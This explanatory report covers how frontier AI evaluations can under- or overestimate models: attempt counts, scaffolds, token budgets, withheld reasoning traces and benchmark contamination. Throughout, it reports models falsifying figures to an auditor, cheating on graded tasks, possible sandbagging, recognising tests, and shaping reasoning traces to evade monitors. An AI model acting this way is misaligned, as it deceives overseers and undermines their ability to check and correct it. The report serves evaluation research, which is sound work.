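Whether a few days of testing are enough depends on the question. The AISI could give a limited answer in three days because its question was narrow and its tasks were ready to run. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the newsletter writer thezvi argued that giving outside testers only days "is not enough time", though he thought he would probably have been comfortable with the release if the testing had been adequate.

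### One attempt or ten

A short test often means few attempts at each task. If a model has a probability p of succeeding on each attempt, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 65%.

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that p stays the same. Real attempts often break these assumptions, because a model may make the same mistake every time. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each task in half of a test on any attempt, and can never solve the other half, its average success rate on one attempt is still 10%. But ten attempts at each task would solve only about 45% of the tasks.

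0.5 × (1 − 0.8^10) ≈ 0.45

Evaluators can use the same reasoning to work out what they can conclude from a run of failures. A model with a true success rate of 26% would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. Ten failures therefore don't rule out a model that succeeds on a quarter of its attempts, and an attacker who could keep trying would soon succeed with such a model.

0.74^10 ≈ 0.05

Rare misconduct is even easier to miss. If a model sabotaged research in one interaction out of 1,000, an evaluator who ran 300 interactions would have a 74% chance of seeing no sabotage.

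0.999^300 ≈ 0.74

The number of attempts an evaluator should allow depends on the threat. A hacker can often try an exploit repeatedly and see immediately when it works, so the best of many attempts is a fair measure. Someone following a laboratory protocol may spend weeks on each attempt without learning what went wrong, so the success rate on a single attempt is a better measure of that threat. Developers often choose the more demanding measure. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 up to 30 attempts in its hacking tests, enough to turn a 10% success rate into 96% if attempts are independent. In one of the jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model counts as robust only if it withstands every attack in a series. If each attack independently had a 1% chance of working, a model would withstand a series of 100 only 37% of the time.

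Repeated runs also make an average more precise. SecureBio ran GPT-5.5 at least ten times on its biology tests and at least 20 times on the protein-design tasks, and reported the mean. A mean does not measure what a persistent user could get by keeping the best result.

### The same model in a different scaffold

In 2025, METR noted that it had tested o3 only with simple scaffolds and expected more effort to improve the model's performance. Later comparisons give some idea of how large the improvement can be.

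Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to speed up a kernel, a small program that does the heavy computing in an AI model. The model's best version ran 190 times faster than the original in the company's standard scaffold and 427 times faster in an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup takes a human expert about 8 hours and a 300-fold speedup about 40 hours. By that estimate, changing the scaffold raised the model's best result from just under 8 hours of expert work to more than 40. Anthropic saw this as a sign that its current tools, rather than the model, were the limit. This was only one task, and the company compared best results rather than averages, so the difference may not be typical.

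Anthropic also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. The model scored 57.5% in Terminus-2, a scaffold that Anthropic used for every developer's models, and 64.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 65.4% in Terminus-2, so it led by about 8 points when both models used that scaffold and by less than 1 point when OpenAI's model used Codex.

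The gap was much wider for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments that people can solve without training. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a score of 99.9%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured that score in a harness with features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context, the text it can draw on as it works. On the same day, the model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer. The foundation treats the lower score as the one to compare with other models.

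The 62.7% is useful for comparing Astra with a rival tested under the same conditions, while the 99.9% is a better measure of what Astra can do, since it reached that score with existing tools. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities usually need to know what a model can do, and they are unlikely to find out with a scaffold they built in a week for several developers' models.

Some changes matter less. When Anthropic prompted Opus 4.6 to use its tools as often as possible and write its own tests first, the model's score on a widely used set of software problems rose from 80.8% to 81.4%.

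Developers can also use settings that outsiders lack. OpenAI tested GPT-5 for severe risks at the highest level of detail the model was trained to produce, which was above any setting in the public API, and said that this setting can affect scores. An evaluator limited to the public settings would have tested a slightly different system, even with the same tasks and checkpoint.

### Token budgets in hacking tests

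The best evidence on computing budgets comes from the UK AISI's hacking tests, in which models have to break into simulated networks step by step. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, also kept improving up to that limit, and AISI expected further gains beyond it.

AISI found that success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens per attempt, so each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points. If each doubling added 4 points, an evaluator would need five doublings, or 32 times as many tokens, to go from 40% to 60%.

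20 ÷ 4 = 5

2^5 = 32

A low budget may miss the hardest tasks, though it is tempting because the last few points take far more tokens than the first. In AISI's set of narrower hacking tasks, models solved around 8% of them only once the budget reached 10 million tokens, and some of these needed up to 50 million. Larger budgets also help in other subjects. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%.

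A fixed computing budget restricts models most on long tasks. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* describes a comparison of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 hacking tasks from the AISI. A model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person one minute, millions on a one-hour task and billions on a one-week task. Based on the first two of these round figures, a task that takes a person 60 times as long needs about 1,000 times as many tokens, so a task twice as long would need about three times as many.

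log(1,000) ÷ log(60) ≈ 1.7

2^1.7 ≈ 3.2

A model that runs out of tokens on a long task gets the same score as one that could never have done it. A larger computing budget helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit, and helps little when feedback is missing or slow. It therefore matters more for a hacking test than for a test of biological advice, where the model can't try the experiment.

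AISI itself uses a much smaller budget to estimate time horizons for hacking. It sets a limit of 2.5 million tokens, which it calls relatively low. The low limit keeps the horizons measurable and lets the institute compare models fairly. But recent models gain more than older ones from extra tokens, so a fixed limit also hides some of the progress between them.

The institute's samples were large enough to show that more tokens help but too small to give precise success rates, and its curves could shift with more data. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that the institute still recommends always interpreting a model's measured cyber risk together with the budget used to measure it. The institute also warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive." An evaluator that relies on free tokens from the developer needs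 the developer to agree to that expense.

### Developers' case for shorter tests

Developers argue that a minor update needs less testing than a new generation of models. Charnock and colleagues accept this and suggest that basic access with little background information may be enough for such updates. Anthropic relies on a similar comparison in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. It judged the model no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk.

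The argument is weaker when a model is close to a danger threshold, because a small step may be enough to cross it. Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff about Opus 4.6, and none thought it was a bigger improvement than the previous model had been. Yet Anthropic called its case that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher "more tenuous than for any previous model". The distance to the threshold is a better guide to how much testing a model needs than the size of the update, but neither the developer nor the evaluator knows that distance well without a thorough test.

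Delay is also a burden for developers. According to thezvi, Anthropic now releases a new model every month or two, so a four-week evaluation could take up half the time between releases or more. But haste can weaken the developer's own tests too. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was testing it and to analyse the results. The company didn't think this posed a significant risk with Opus 4.6, but acknowledged that it could let a misaligned model influence its own evaluation.

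Some of the testing could happen earlier. METR noted that if it had found serious risks in GPT-5, the best time to take precautions would have passed before it received access, because those risks also arise from OpenAI's internal use of the model and from theft of its weights. It recommended assessing such risks before or during training, with a margin for further progress. Evaluators could then repair tasks and adapt their scaffolds before the final weeks, when delay hurts the developer most. More staff and parallel runs would also help, but only up to a point, because rerunning a faulty task isn't useful until someone has found the fault.

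Developers can save evaluators time by supplying their own scaffold. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a "Codex harness setup guide for third-party assessors". GPT-5.2-Codex gained 7 points in OpenAI's scaffold, which suggests that such a guide could correct a large underestimate with little effort from the developer. A guide is also more useful than an assurance like the one OpenAI gave METR for GPT-5, that it knew of no elicitation techniques or internal tools that would "drastically improve performance". That assurance did not rule out smaller gains, which could still matter near a threshold.

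When a developer supplies the scaffold, the evaluator has to trust that the guide describes the best set-up available, including every tool and setting the developer's own staff use. The scaffold's prompts may also affect how often a model cheats, so a developer could make its model look better behaved by adding a line of instruction, perhaps without meaning to. If every developer supplies its own scaffold, evaluators can't tell whether one model beats another because of the model or the software around it.

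Evaluators can reduce this dependence by running the same tasks in both scaffolds and publishing both scores, as the ARC Prize Foundation did for Astra, but this takes more time and tokens, which are already scarce in a short evaluation. They would also need to be able to read the supplied scaffold's code and prompts. METR gave time-horizon figures for Sol only from its own, simpler harness, and those figures were already in dispute because the model cheated. Its report therefore does not show whether Sol would have done better or cheated less in Codex.

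## Withheld reasoning traces

Even with the right checkpoint, a good scaffold and enough tokens, an evaluator has to work out why the model succeeded or failed. Much of the evidence is in the reasoning trace, which the developer can show in full, summarize or hide.

### Raw traces, summaries and final answers

A raw trace contains the model's full reasoning, including false starts, guesses about the purpose of the task and plans it later drops. An evaluator with raw traces can use another model to search thousands of them for signs of cheating or sandbagging, then read the suspicious ones in full.

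Often a second model writes a summary of the trace for each answer, though a developer's staff may also summarise what they saw across many traces. In both cases the developer controls what the summary keeps. A summariser that turns four pages of reasoning into one paragraph might drop a single sentence about failing on purpose, even if nobody told it to, because the rest of the reasoning was about the task.

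An evaluator without the reasoning trace sees only the model's reply and any commands it ran with tools. A correct answer can come from sound or spurious reasoning, and *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) points out that nobody can tell which without the trace. According to the same paper, developers of closed models typically hide the raw trace and provide only answers, summaries or coarse controls over reasoning.

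*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that external evaluators "rarely — if ever" received reasoning traces up to January 2026. In 2025, however, OpenAI let METR read GPT-5's traces in some of its tests and gave Apollo Research limited access to them. Outsiders have few substitutes for traces, because developers of many leading models do not share the weights or the activations (the numbers a model computes as it works). *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) therefore recommends written traces as the most general way to check how a model reached its answer.

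### Five explanations for one failed task

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to break into a practice server and retrieve a hidden string. After an hour the model replies that it couldn't find the string, and scores zero. The table gives five possible explanations and what the evaluator would see in each case, apart from the log of the model's commands.

| What happened | Final answer | Summary | Raw trace |
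|---|---|---|---|
| Inability: the model misunderstood the server's encryption | A report of failure | The methods it tried, perhaps without the mistake | The step where it went wrong |
| Refusal: the model took the task for a real attack and stopped trying | An open refusal, or the same report of failure | Possibly a mention of safety | The decision to stop and the reason for it |
| Broken environment: the server never started | The same report, perhaps with a complaint about errors | Connection problems | Each error and the model's guesses about the cause |
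| Cheating: the model searched the grading software for the string and didn't find it | The same report | Possibly only "searched the files" | The plan to get around the task |
| Sandbagging: the model found a way in and didn't use it | The same report | Possibly only "considered several approaches" | The way in and the plan to fail, if the model wrote them down |

Evaluators can still learn some of what happened without reasoning traces. They run the practice server, so they can check whether it started, and the command log would show if the model opened the grading software's files. Traces are most useful for distinguishing inability from quiet refusal and sandbagging, because the model may run the same commands and then stop in all three cases.

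Evaluators can recognize some failures without a reasoning trace. When SecureBio ran its longer biology tasks on GPT-5 with safeguards on, the model refused every prompt. Other failures are easy to misread without a trace. In one test, OpenAI deliberately broke the browsing tools, and o3 gave deceptive answers 61% of the time, compared with 11% for GPT-5. An evaluator who saw only a confident wrong answer might conclude that the model lacked the knowledge, when in fact a tool was broken and the model hadn't said so.

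When a developer withholds the reasoning trace, an evaluator can misinterpret the model's score. An evaluator who misses a refusal or sandbagging will underestimate the model's capability, and one who misses cheating will overestimate it. In tests of conduct, an evaluator may trust good behaviour too much without knowing that the model recognised the test.

### What the traces showed about GPT-5

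In one run of METR's evaluation, GPT-5 correctly identified its task in its reasoning trace as a well-known METR challenge called "Fix Embedding". In other runs it named the wrong test or the wrong evaluator. METR would not have learned of these guesses from the model's answers alone.

METR also used the traces to look for sandbagging, or strategic underperformance. Its *Progress Report* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not sandbagging. The same review found many cases of cheating.

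The monitor found no sandbagging in 789 runs. If it could catch every case, METR could be 95% confident that GPT-5 sandbagged in fewer than about 0.4% of runs like these. If it caught only half, the limit would be about 0.8%.

3 ÷ 789 ≈ 0.004

3 ÷ (0.5 × 789) ≈ 0.008

The calculation does not rule out sandbagging by a model that doesn't write about it. METR acknowledged that it had not taken rigorous countermeasures and that a sufficiently capable model could undermine its tests. METR thought GPT-5 was very unlikely to be such a model, partly because its abilities were in line with the trend and partly because OpenAI had answered a checklist of questions about its training.

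Apollo Research tested GPT-5 in situations where deceiving someone would help it reach a goal. In one test, the model had to report measurements to an auditor, and honest figures could lead regulators to shut the organisation down. GPT-5 reported a false value in 3% of runs, and in 21% when the prompt stated the goal more forcefully. In a run about a refrigerator's temperature, the model invented a backup refrigerator and made up a reading for it. An evaluator who saw only the answer might take this for carelessness. In other cases, Apollo found that GPT-5 made up similar excuses in one part of its trace and described the action as deceptive in another.

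Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* gives GPT-5 an average deception rate of 2.46% across 24 environments, about half of o3's 5.12%. Those figures may overstate the improvement, because in 48% of samples GPT-5 reasoned about how the environment would grade it and which behaviour would earn a reward or a penalty. In 14% it recognised that the environment was testing its alignment, for instance its honesty.

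A model that reasons this way might be honest in a test because it is generally honest, or because it has worked out that honesty will pass the test. The auditor sees the same honest report in either case. Apollo therefore could not rule out that GPT-5 behaved better in the tests than it would elsewhere.

OpenAI's system card reported that GPT-5 showed less awareness of being tested in the runs where it acted covertly. In Apollo's updated figures, the model recognised an alignment test in 14.4% of all samples but in only 7.2% of those with covert actions. It therefore acted covertly about half as often when it recognised such a test as it did overall.

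7.2 ÷ 14.4 = 0.5

Apollo Research looked more closely and found that differences between the environments explained the correlation between recognising a test and behaving well. Within most environments, the correlation was not significant. In one, GPT-5 was more likely to act covertly when it recognised the test, apparently because it reasoned longer about the ethical conflict in those runs. Apollo no longer regards the correlation as clear evidence that the model adjusted its behaviour.

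This doesn't show that GPT-5 behaved the same whether or not it suspected a test, because Apollo could count only the suspicions that the model wrote down. If GPT-5 suspected a test in every run but mentioned it in only some of them, the two groups would look alike. Apollo suggests more direct experiments, such as making scenarios look more or less like tests, or adding and removing the suspicion in the model's reasoning. The second experiment would require the developer to let evaluators edit traces as well as read them.

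### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even an evaluator with raw traces may be unable to settle on a single score. METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's traces, but its estimate of the model's 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) when it counted detected cheating as failure, 71 hours (13 to 11,400) when it discarded it, and over 270 hours when it counted it as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

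METR estimates a time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. In simplified form, the probability of success on a task that takes a person t hours is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here h is the time horizon, the task length t at which the probability of success is 50%, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A strong model solves nearly all the short tasks, so a few long ones largely determine h. If the model cheated on those, the estimate depends on how METR counts those attempts.

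Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to do the task, when it may have taken a shortcut. Discarding those attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval runs up to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success gives a figure far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks and credits the model with work it didn't do.

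An evaluator who missed all the cheating METR detected would have reported the highest figure. METR does not attribute its detection to traces alone, and both its examples, the exploits and the extracted source code, left evidence outside the trace. Sol's detected cheating rate was the highest METR had found in any public model on the same scaffold, and the true rate may be higher. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes cheating by other models too, in some apparently successful runs on long tasks.

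Traces can help an evaluator choose between the three treatments. If a model works honestly for a long time, gets stuck and then looks for the answer, it probably couldn't do the task. If it goes straight to the grading software, the evaluator can't tell whether it could have done the task. The evaluator would learn more by closing the loophole and running the task again, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6's BrowseComp answers.

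### Why developers withhold traces

According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), developers have legitimate reasons to keep raw traces from the public. A rival could train its own model on the traces, a practice called distillation, and get some of the benefit of the developer's research without paying for it. Traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer, so publishing them could partly undermine its safeguards. They may also reveal trade secrets, such as how an unreleased product works.

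Developers still take copying seriously. OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation for GPT-6.2 Astra, as reported by thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Keeping traces from the public may even make them more reliable, because a developer whose customers could read every trace would be tempted to train the model to write nothing embarrassing. METR praised OpenAI for not training Sol against its trace, because such training encourages a model to conceal its intentions.

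These reasons are much weaker when the reader is an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement. Such an evaluator is not a competitor, and a cap on the number of traces, like the one OpenAI set for Apollo, limits the damage from a leak. Davies and Bearman recommend giving qualified outsiders raw, unsummarised traces through an API, under clear terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have shared raw traces from internal models with METR for a joint risk assessment. Google DeepMind has said it may grant such access when it is proportionate to a specific purpose. Given these precedents, a developer that refuses to share raw traces with an evaluator under a similar agreement would need a more specific reason than security.

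Even when an evaluator has confidential access to reasoning traces, the public still has to rely on the evaluator's account. METR removed some of the longer trace extracts from its public report on GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR wrote in a comment on the forum LessWrong that none of the redactions affected the report's conclusions, but readers can't check that.

### How far evaluators can trust a trace

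A trace is faithful if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. Davies and Bearman describe three ways a trace can be unfaithful, each of which needs a different test.

The model may choose an answer first and then write a plausible justification. An evaluator can test for this by putting a hint in the prompt. If the hint changes the answer but does not appear in the trace, the trace is incomplete.

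A model may also need the extra computation it gets from writing a long trace, even if the words don't describe that computation. An evaluator can test for this by altering or removing parts of the trace and checking whether the model's performance changes as it would if the model relied on what the words say.

Finally, the model may hide information in its choice or order of words, which is called steganography. If an evaluator rewords the trace without changing its apparent meaning and the model then does worse, the exact wording probably carried information that a reader would miss.

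An evaluator who sees only summaries can't properly run any of these tests. If a summary doesn't mention the hint, either the model or the summariser may have left it out. The tests for hidden computation and steganography also require the evaluator to change the trace and have the model continue from the altered version, so read-only access is not enough.

There is good evidence that traces are informative when a task is hard. METR gave models questions that they could answer only by using a clue. When a model needed written reasoning to use the clue, its trace almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that it had done so. When OpenAI tested monitors on GPT-5 across 24 environments, those given the trace did substantially better than those given only the model's actions, and longer traces generally helped.

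Traces have also helped outsiders investigate a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, later examined the incident. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, wrote that the investigation would have been much harder without traces, as quoted in Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

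These findings are less reassuring about simple forms of sandbagging. A model would probably have to reason at length to sabotage a research project unnoticed, but it needs very little reasoning to pick a wrong answer on a multiple-choice test and might write none of it down. Many tests of hazardous knowledge are multiple-choice, so a trace with no sign of sandbagging is weaker evidence of full effort on those tests than on a long software task.

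A monitor can miss deception even when the evidence is in the trace. OpenAI tested its deception monitor on conversations it had already labelled. About 19% of the conversations the monitor flagged were not deceptive, and it missed about 16% of the deceptive ones. An outside evaluator could remove the false alarms by reading the flagged traces, but would have to read a sample of the others to find deception the monitor had missed.

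The developer can also make traces less reliable through training. If it penalises a model whenever a trace contains a plan to cheat, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by cheating without writing down the plan. Training may well favour the second if cheating still earns a reward. Davies and Bearman warn that such penalties can teach models to hide bad intentions instead of changing what they do. The resulting traces would look just like those of an honest model, so an evaluator needs to know what the developer rewarded and penalised.

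### Newer models' traces are harder to monitor

In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows more about what Astra can do when told to than about what it normally does. OpenAI said the results made it important to develop ways to audit models beyond reading their traces.

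OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. But METR had said that seeing fewer signs of misbehaviour in Sol's successors could worry it, so evaluators would need evidence from Astra's actions to tell whether it behaved better or had become better at hiding misbehaviour.

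Other developers have reported similar difficulties. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models, but still considered its traces legible and informative. Davies and Bearman note that Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models. OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring in some tests, and showed more signs of evaluation awareness.

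The Russian business outlet Инк reports that OpenAI's researchers link the decline to design choices and cost as well as growing ability. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a stronger one that writes little. It is easier to monitor but uses more computing power. The researchers cautioned that a model's control over its trace does not prove deception. In some tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors.

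Media reports say that Astra uses looped transformers, a design that lets a model do more of its reasoning before it writes anything. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further, until people could not understand models' reasoning at all.

What is true of one model's traces may not hold for the next. In its risk assessment of February and March 2026, METR concluded, partly from confidential information about the models' architecture, that monitoring was likely to work because the most capable models at four developers could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give qualified outsiders the relevant architectural details along with the traces, so they can check whether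 a model still needs to write out its reasoning. Anthropic has said it would "generally seek" to share such details when they are highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warned of a high risk of accidental leaks.

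## Tuning models to known evaluations

Developers know in advance most of the tests their models will face. Many benchmarks are public, outside evaluators reuse tasks from one model to the next, and system cards describe what each test measures. GPT-5 recognised one of METR's tasks by name. Training can prepare a model for a particular test, sometimes without anyone at the company planning it. The score then poorly predicts how the model would do on similar problems it had not seen. The table lists five ways this can happen.

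| Route | What happens | Usual effect on the score | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Test items or answers get into the training data | Higher measured capability | The model reproduces details that the question doesn't contain |
| Practice on similar tasks | The developer trains the model on tasks of the same kind | Higher measured capability, partly earned | The model's lead disappears once its rivals get the same practice |
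| Selection | The developer tests many variants and publishes the best result | Higher on whatever the developer selects for | The score drops when someone tests the chosen variant afresh |
| Training on test-like scenarios | The model learns good conduct in scenes that resemble alignment tests | Better measured behaviour | Conduct is worse in scenes that look less like tests |
| Suppression | The model learns to fail recognisable tests of dangerous capability | Lower measured capability | A little training on the test brings the ability back |

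### Test items in the training data

The best-documented recent case of contamination involves SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. Each comes from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report or request and the project's code from before the issue was resolved, and hidden tests check whether the model's changes work. Many AI developers train on public code, which includes these projects, so a model may already have seen the answers.

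OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company, which created the benchmark in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a detail of the original solution, such as the name of a new function, that the problem description did not mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

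These faults helped expose contamination, because a model that passes such a test has probably seen the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a new Django parameter called edit_only, and the model wrote in its reasoning trace that Django had added this parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2".

The faults also limit how high an honest score can go. They affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set.

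0.594 × 138 ≈ 82

82 ÷ 500 ≈ 0.16

If the other problems are sound, a model that had never seen the answers would be unlikely to score much above 84%. The best score was already 80.9% by the time of the audit, so a rise of more than a few points would have suggested memorized answers more than greater skill.

OpenAI then tested what models had memorized. It gave GPT-5 the problems and their solutions, and up to 15 turns per problem to elicit those details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2 produced one solution almost exactly from a snippet of the problem description. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's ID to reproduce details of its description and solution. GPT-5's questions could have revealed the answers, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks, and staff read the published examples.

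The audit is good evidence that models from three rival developers had trained on some of the test, but weaker evidence of how much this raised their scores. OpenAI said models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but it did not publish a count of contaminated problems or an estimate of the points gained. It did not accuse anyone of cheating, and its own model was among the contaminated ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, now labels the test "Flawed" on the *SWE-bench Verified* page of its benchmark site. OpenAI recommends a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model that could recite a complete solution.

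Developers can search their training data for test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 problems from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with similar meaning. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that a search for identical passages alone misses paraphrased test items and can miss datasets derived from a benchmark without copying its wording. Searching for similar meaning is much easier with 1,535 tasks than with a large part of the public web. Benchmark publishers can help by password-protecting the files or adding a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers find and exclude them.

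Contamination of a dangerous-capability test would produce false alarms, which are safer than false reassurance but still harmful. An evaluator who knows that a test has leaked may dismiss a genuine high score. OpenAI's safety framework includes tracking how well models do software work on their own, and the company lost one of its main measures of this.

### Practice on the same kind of task

A developer can keep every test item out of the training data and still train the model on very similar tasks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* and don't regard it as malpractice. Teaching a base model to answer questions or solve maths problems is part of making it useful, and the skill carries over to new questions.

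The difficulty comes when someone compares two models that have had different amounts of practice. The researchers tested 56 base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after it. From around that date, developers' reports began to mention adding instructions and question-and-answer material to early training, or choosing the training data by its effect on benchmark scores. The researchers then fitted this equation to the scores:

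A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is the compute used to train it, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Models start to do better than guessing once log C passes c, and α sets how fast they improve after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage over older models with the same training compute. θ was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

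Next, the researchers trained all 56 models further on the same data. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant. The older models had improved far more, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on plenty of similar questions.

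The researchers also created the advantage themselves by training some of the older models on the practice material. Those models outscored the other older models by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Giving both groups more practice erased the lead.

Another experiment suggests that practice contributed more to these results than memorised test items did, though memorisation could explain some of them. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage when the researchers scored each possible answer by how likely the model was to write it. When the researchers presented the same questions with four lettered options, as in MMLU, the newer models did clearly better. A model that had memorised the answers should have done well in both formats, so the newer models had apparently become better at multiple-choice tests.

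That is real learning, but it makes the ranking misleading. Someone choosing between two models might pay more for the higher-scoring one, even though a little extra training would have made the other just as good. The error could be more serious in a dangerous-capability test, where a model may score low only because it has had no practice at that kind of task. An attacker who could train it further might close the gap quickly.

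The original study mostly used models with at most 70 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but the researchers found much the same with 36 chat and instruction-following models and on five more benchmarks. The practice has continued. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* describes training models on tasks done by typing commands, and its benchmarks include Terminal-Bench, which tests the same skill. The search for duplicates rules out some copying, but a model trained on 1,535 of these tasks still isn't comparable to one trained on none.

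The gains from practicing for an evaluation can also be narrow. *The Leaderboard Illusion* compares versions of a model trained on mixtures containing different shares of data from the voting site LMArena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for other tasks. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the result doesn't show what human voters would prefer. This is a fair limit on the finding, although *The Leaderboard Illusion* also cites a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and LMArena's own rankings.

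Developers do not have equal access to this practice material. A company that serves its own model to LMArena can collect every prompt that visitors send to that model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data on the site.

### Choosing the best of many variants

Entering more variants gives a developer more data and more scores to choose from. The same paper studied this using about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers also sampled live votes in early 2025 to find models that companies were testing under anonymous names. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before Llama 4's release, or 43 including those on the site's separate leaderboard for image tasks. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none.

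Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on LMArena. They called the private testing an undisclosed policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for. Both accounts could be accurate if few smaller developers knew what the policy allowed.

To see why the number of variants matters, suppose that a developer enters 27 equally good variants. Each gets a score equal to its true quality plus a random error, because different visitors happen to vote on it. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of the 27 scores will on average exceed the true value by about 2σ:

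27 × ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)²⁶ dx ≈ 2.0

In this formula, φ(x) is the normal density at x, and Φ(x)²⁶ is the probability that the other 26 errors are all smaller than x. The gain grows slowly with the number of variants, from about 0.6σ for the better of two to about 1.5σ for the best of 10 and 2.2σ for the best of 50.

The random error in a model's score has a standard deviation, σ, that depends on how many people vote. The researchers entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069 with margins of error of about 21 points each. If those are 95% margins, σ is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points above their average.

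21 ÷ 1.96 ≈ 11

2.0 × 11 ≈ 22

Four other models ranked between the two copies, so a gain of that size could move a model up several places. As LMArena pointed out, the two margins overlap and the difference is ordinary statistical noise, but a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from that noise.

The two sides differ most over the size of the gain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* says in one place that testing 10 variants adds about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. Both figures come from simulations, which must differ, since testing more variants should produce a larger gain. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. If the variants were equally good, that would imply a standard deviation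 (σ) of about 5 points in their scores, which is plausible if each variant gets more votes than Cohere's copies did.

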